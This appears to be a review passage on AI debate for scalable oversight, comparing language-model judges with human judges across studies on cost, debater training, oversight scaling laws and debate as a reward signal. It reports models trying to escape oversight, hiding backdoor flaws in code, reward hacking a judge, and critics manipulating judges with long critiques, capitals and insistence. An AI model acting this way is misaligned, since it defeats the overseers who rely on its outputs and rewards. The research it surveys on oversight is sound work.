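A study can be expensive even when each judgment is cheap. At 1.2 cents each, the 5 million model calls in Kenton and colleagues (2024) would cost $60,000, more than Khan and colleagues spent on wages for all their human judges. The true cost may be much lower, since some of the models were small and Google DeepMind could run Gemini itself. But a university might need a substantial computing grant to repeat the whole study.

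The savings are largest when researchers train debaters. In reinforcement learning, a model produces a batch of debates, receives a reward for each, changes slightly and produces another batch. A modest run of 100 batches with 512 debates each needs 51,200 judgments. At 11 minutes each, people would need about 9,400 hours, which would cost $150,000 at $16 an hour. A language model judge could do the work for about $600. Few academic groups could have paid people for even one such run, and researchers usually need several.

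### Training debaters at a university

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), by Arnesen, Rein and Michael at New York University, trained debaters with a model judge. The researchers first trained Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, on debate transcripts that Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues had collected. The model then debated copies of itself and learned to favor the speeches that made the judge more confident in its side.

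GPT-4 Turbo served as the judge in place of people. Before further training, it sided with the consultant 72 percent of the time, although consultants were right only half the time. The probabilities it gave were also overconfident. The team corrected both problems by training it on human judgments from the same two earlier studies.

Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, but training consultants did not improve it. The team also showed the judge two consultants at once, who argued for opposite answers without responding to each other. This achieved most of debate's advantage over a single consultant, so hearing both sides seems to have mattered more than rebuttal. But accuracy did not rise as these consultants became more persuasive.

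### Oversight as a game between models

At MIT, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as models improve. They matched many models against each other in four games, with one as the overseer and the other trying to escape oversight. Each model received a separate rating for each role, using the Elo formula from chess:

P(overseer wins) = 1 ÷ [1 + 10^((S − O) ÷ 400)]

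O is the overseer's rating in the game and S is the other model's. If the ratings are equal, the overseer has a 50 percent chance of winning. If the other model is rated 400 points higher, the chance falls to 9 percent.

The team then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, measured by Chatbot Arena ratings. In Debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and another inspects it. Attackers gained more from general ability than inspectors did, mainly because the more capable attackers produced flaws that worked, not because their flaws were harder to find.

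Engels and colleagues used these patterns to estimate how often a chain of models would succeed, with each trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one. For a difference of 400 points in general ability between the first and last models, they estimated a success rate of 51.7 percent in Debate and between 9.4 and 13.5 percent in the other three games. The chain works only if every step succeeds, so five steps with a 90 percent chance each would work only 59 percent of the time.

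This kind of study needs many overseers with different measured abilities. In one of the games, the team ran 50 rounds for each pair of models. Recruiting people for that many rounds would have been impractical, and people have no Chatbot Arena rating to place them on the same scale as the models. The results therefore describe how one model oversees another, and give little evidence of where a human overseer would fall on that scale.

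### Debate as a reward signal

By 2026, researchers were using debate to supply the reward in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where one model's verdict determines another model's reward. The usual danger is reward hacking, where the model in training learns to get high rewards from the judge without doing the task well.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studied this at Google DeepMind with competition-style math problems. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged solutions written by a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress. When the judge saw only the solution, the reward it gave kept rising while the solver's accuracy rose and then fell.

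They then added a critic, trained from the same model as the solver, which earned more reward when the judge rejected the solution. The solver's best accuracy rose from 72.6 to 74.7 percent and stayed near that level as training continued. Direct training on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent. Debate therefore recovered about 45 percent of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) = 0.45

A two-point gain is small, but the stability matters more on tasks without an answer key, because nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

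The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. In early experiments it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also left less room for detailed objections. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that critics still used bold type and capital letters and insisted that the judge had to reject the solution.

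In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps the judge without any training. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the criticism. Neither condition held in the other two. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but researchers could cheaply check for both conditions before starting an expensive training run.

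In the successful pairings, the judge approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers it had accepted when a solver defended its own work. A single critique without rebuttals produced nearly all of the improvement, so a shorter procedure may do almost as well as a full debate.

### More universities, mostly without participants

Universities produced much of this work. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a project led from the University of Chicago, had two models try to settle their disagreement instead of trying to win. The judge was right 62.1 percent of the time on difficult expert questions, compared with 49.2 percent after a standard debate. But the method assumes that both models are honestly looking for the right answer, and a supervisor often can't know whether they are.

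In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou at Harvard trained models in the prover-estimator version of debate, which UK AISI had wanted people to test. By this time, even a bachelor's student could run a debate experiment. Reedi's bachelor's thesis at the University of Groningen, *Optimizing LLMs for Persuasion Improves Generalization*, used two models as debaters and a third as the judge.

These examples suggest that more academics were taking part, especially in small teams without a company's staff or data. The available counts don't separate studies with model judges from other work on oversight, so they don't show how fast the number of these studies grew. None of these university projects recruited new human judges, although NYU reused earlier judges' verdicts.

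### 507 people and 75,000 model judgments

Carro and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether language models can stand in for human judges. They showed debates from the same collection to 507 people and eight language models, and the models made more than 75,000 judgments. At 1.2 cents each, those judgments would cost about $900. The same number of human judgments would cost $220,000, at 11 minutes per judgment and $16 an hour.

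Participants chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. In one condition, the second choice was between a different but related pair of statements. In two others, participants answered after the debate and then discussed it, either with other participants or with two language models. The table gives their accuracy before any discussion, with p-values that Carro and colleagues adjusted for the number of tests.

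| Condition | People | Correct before | Correct after | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate, same statements | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, related statements | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Debate, then discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 0.118 |
| Debate, then discussion with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |

Accuracy rose after debate in all four conditions, but only one increase was statistically significant. In that condition, 19 people switched to the right answer and four switched away from it. The group of 92 started below the 50 percent expected from chance and finished at 57.6 percent, with a margin of error of about ten points. The debate therefore clearly corrected mistakes but may not have made the judges much better than chance.

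Debate's advantage over consultancy is also uncertain. Judges finished nine points higher after debate than after consultancy, but by the earlier sample-size formula, a direct comparison would need about 490 people per condition to detect that difference. Pay also differed, at £16.93 an hour for debate and £11.48 for consultancy.

After talking with other participants, people were more confident, but their accuracy was almost unchanged at 62.2 percent. Combining separate answers worked better. When the researchers grouped participants in threes after the experiment and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent afterward (adjusted p = 0.028).

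The model judges gave a much less consistent picture. This table shows their accuracy without any instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
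| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Below 0.01 |

A team that screened debate with GPT-5.2 as the judge would have kept working on debate, while a team that used Gemma 3 4B would have given up. Neither team could have known in advance which model judged more like a person. All eight model judges started with much higher accuracy than the human judges, probably because they had seen many of the facts in training. This made them poor substitutes on these questions for someone who doesn't know the subject, even though they were weaker than the debater on general benchmarks.

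Carro and colleagues tried to make the models more comparable to people by instructing them to believe something false about the topic. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1 to 8.1 percent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5 to 20.2 percent. The accuracy of people who actually held the false belief rose from 20.0 to 44.4 percent, though this increase was not significant on its own. The models were instructed to keep the assigned perspective but to revise it if the arguments were strong enough. A model that did not change its answer may have been following the first instruction rather than failing to understand the debate.

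The three smallest models were also influenced by the order of the arguments, a weakness unrelated to limited knowledge. With no assigned belief, Llama 3.1 8B was right 83.3 percent of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4 percent when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 did not show this effect in the researchers' tests. Order can influence people too, but there is no reason to expect the effect to be as strong as in a particular small model.

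People and models also differed in how well their confidence tracked their accuracy. In a pooled sample, people who had read debates about the same statements were right 61.3 percent of the time overall and 74.0 percent of the time when they were at least 75 percent confident. Models with an assigned false belief were more confident in the answers that matched it, so their most confident answers were often wrong. A rule that accepts only confident verdicts might therefore work with people but fail with these models.

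Still, these debates involved no hidden text, and no expert had checked the statements. On the hidden stories used by Khan and colleagues, debate was better than consultancy with both a model judge and human judges, although the advantage was 22 points with the model and 10 with people. Models may be better substitutes for people when the missing information is in a text that neither kind of judge can see.

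### Whether the judge is a substitute at all

Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that future developers will use current models to reward the next generation during training. If so, the judge in actual training will be a model, and it doesn't matter whether a model judge resembles a person. People would write the rules of the debate, audit the results and improve the rules when they fail.

Their practical argument is strong. They point out that a single attempt at a long task can reach millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. One million tokens is about 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. An expert paid $100 an hour would cost $5,000 to read one attempt of that length, and training needs a very large number of attempts. Even if wages were lower, training would still have to wait for people to finish reading.

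Bowman's version of debate instead treats "human supervision as a source of trust", and he hopes that every answer people rely on can be traced back to something a person fully understood. A model that judges well does not show that people can. Testing more models can suggest biases to look for in people, but it can't measure how common those biases are.

Each side is right about a different kind of experiment. Researchers who want to know whether training makes a solver exploit Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite should use that model, and hiring people would add little. But they need programmers or doctors to find out whether a programmer or a doctor can catch a lying system. The results of Carro and colleagues are a good reason not to use the first kind of experiment to answer the second question.

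Even when developers use model judges in training, someone has to decide whether the judges' verdicts are good enough, and a person auditing a million-token attempt still has limited time and knowledge. People make fewer judgments, but each one matters more because a single audit may determine whether a developer trusts thousands of automatic verdicts.

### Screening with models and confirming with people

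Researchers can spend less by using models to narrow the options before testing them with people. Liu and colleagues did a version of this when they used six models to select manipulated debates for their human judges. Researchers could also use models to choose which debate rules to test.

Suppose a group has 20 versions of the rules, four of which help people, and that models approve 70 percent of the good versions and 30 percent of the useless ones. About eight versions would pass, and roughly three of them would be good. At the earlier estimate of $4,700 for a full round of online judging, testing those eight on people would cost about $36,000, compared with $94,000 for all 20. The judging for the model screening would cost around $120, at 512 judgments per version. But the models would reject about one of the four good versions, and the group would never test it on people.

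To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to give people some of the versions that the models rejected. They should also screen with several models, since any one of the eight judges above could have been misleading. Human tests can then focus on the versions where the models' results differ.

Models can also reduce the number of people needed for a single test. People judge a random sample of the debates, while a model judges that sample and a much larger set. The researchers then use the model's results on the larger set to correct for a sample that happened to be unusually easy or hard. If the larger set is big enough, the number of human judgments falls to:

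n × (1 − r²)

Here n is the number of human judgments needed without the model, and r is the correlation between the model's correct answers and people's. With a correlation of 0.7, a study that needed 512 judgments would need about 261. With a correlation of 0.3, it would need about 466, which saves less than a tenth of the wages.

The method requires only that the model and people tend to do worse on the same debates, even if the model is less accurate than people or has different biases. Carro and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers could estimate this correlation for each of their judges before paying participants for a new experiment.
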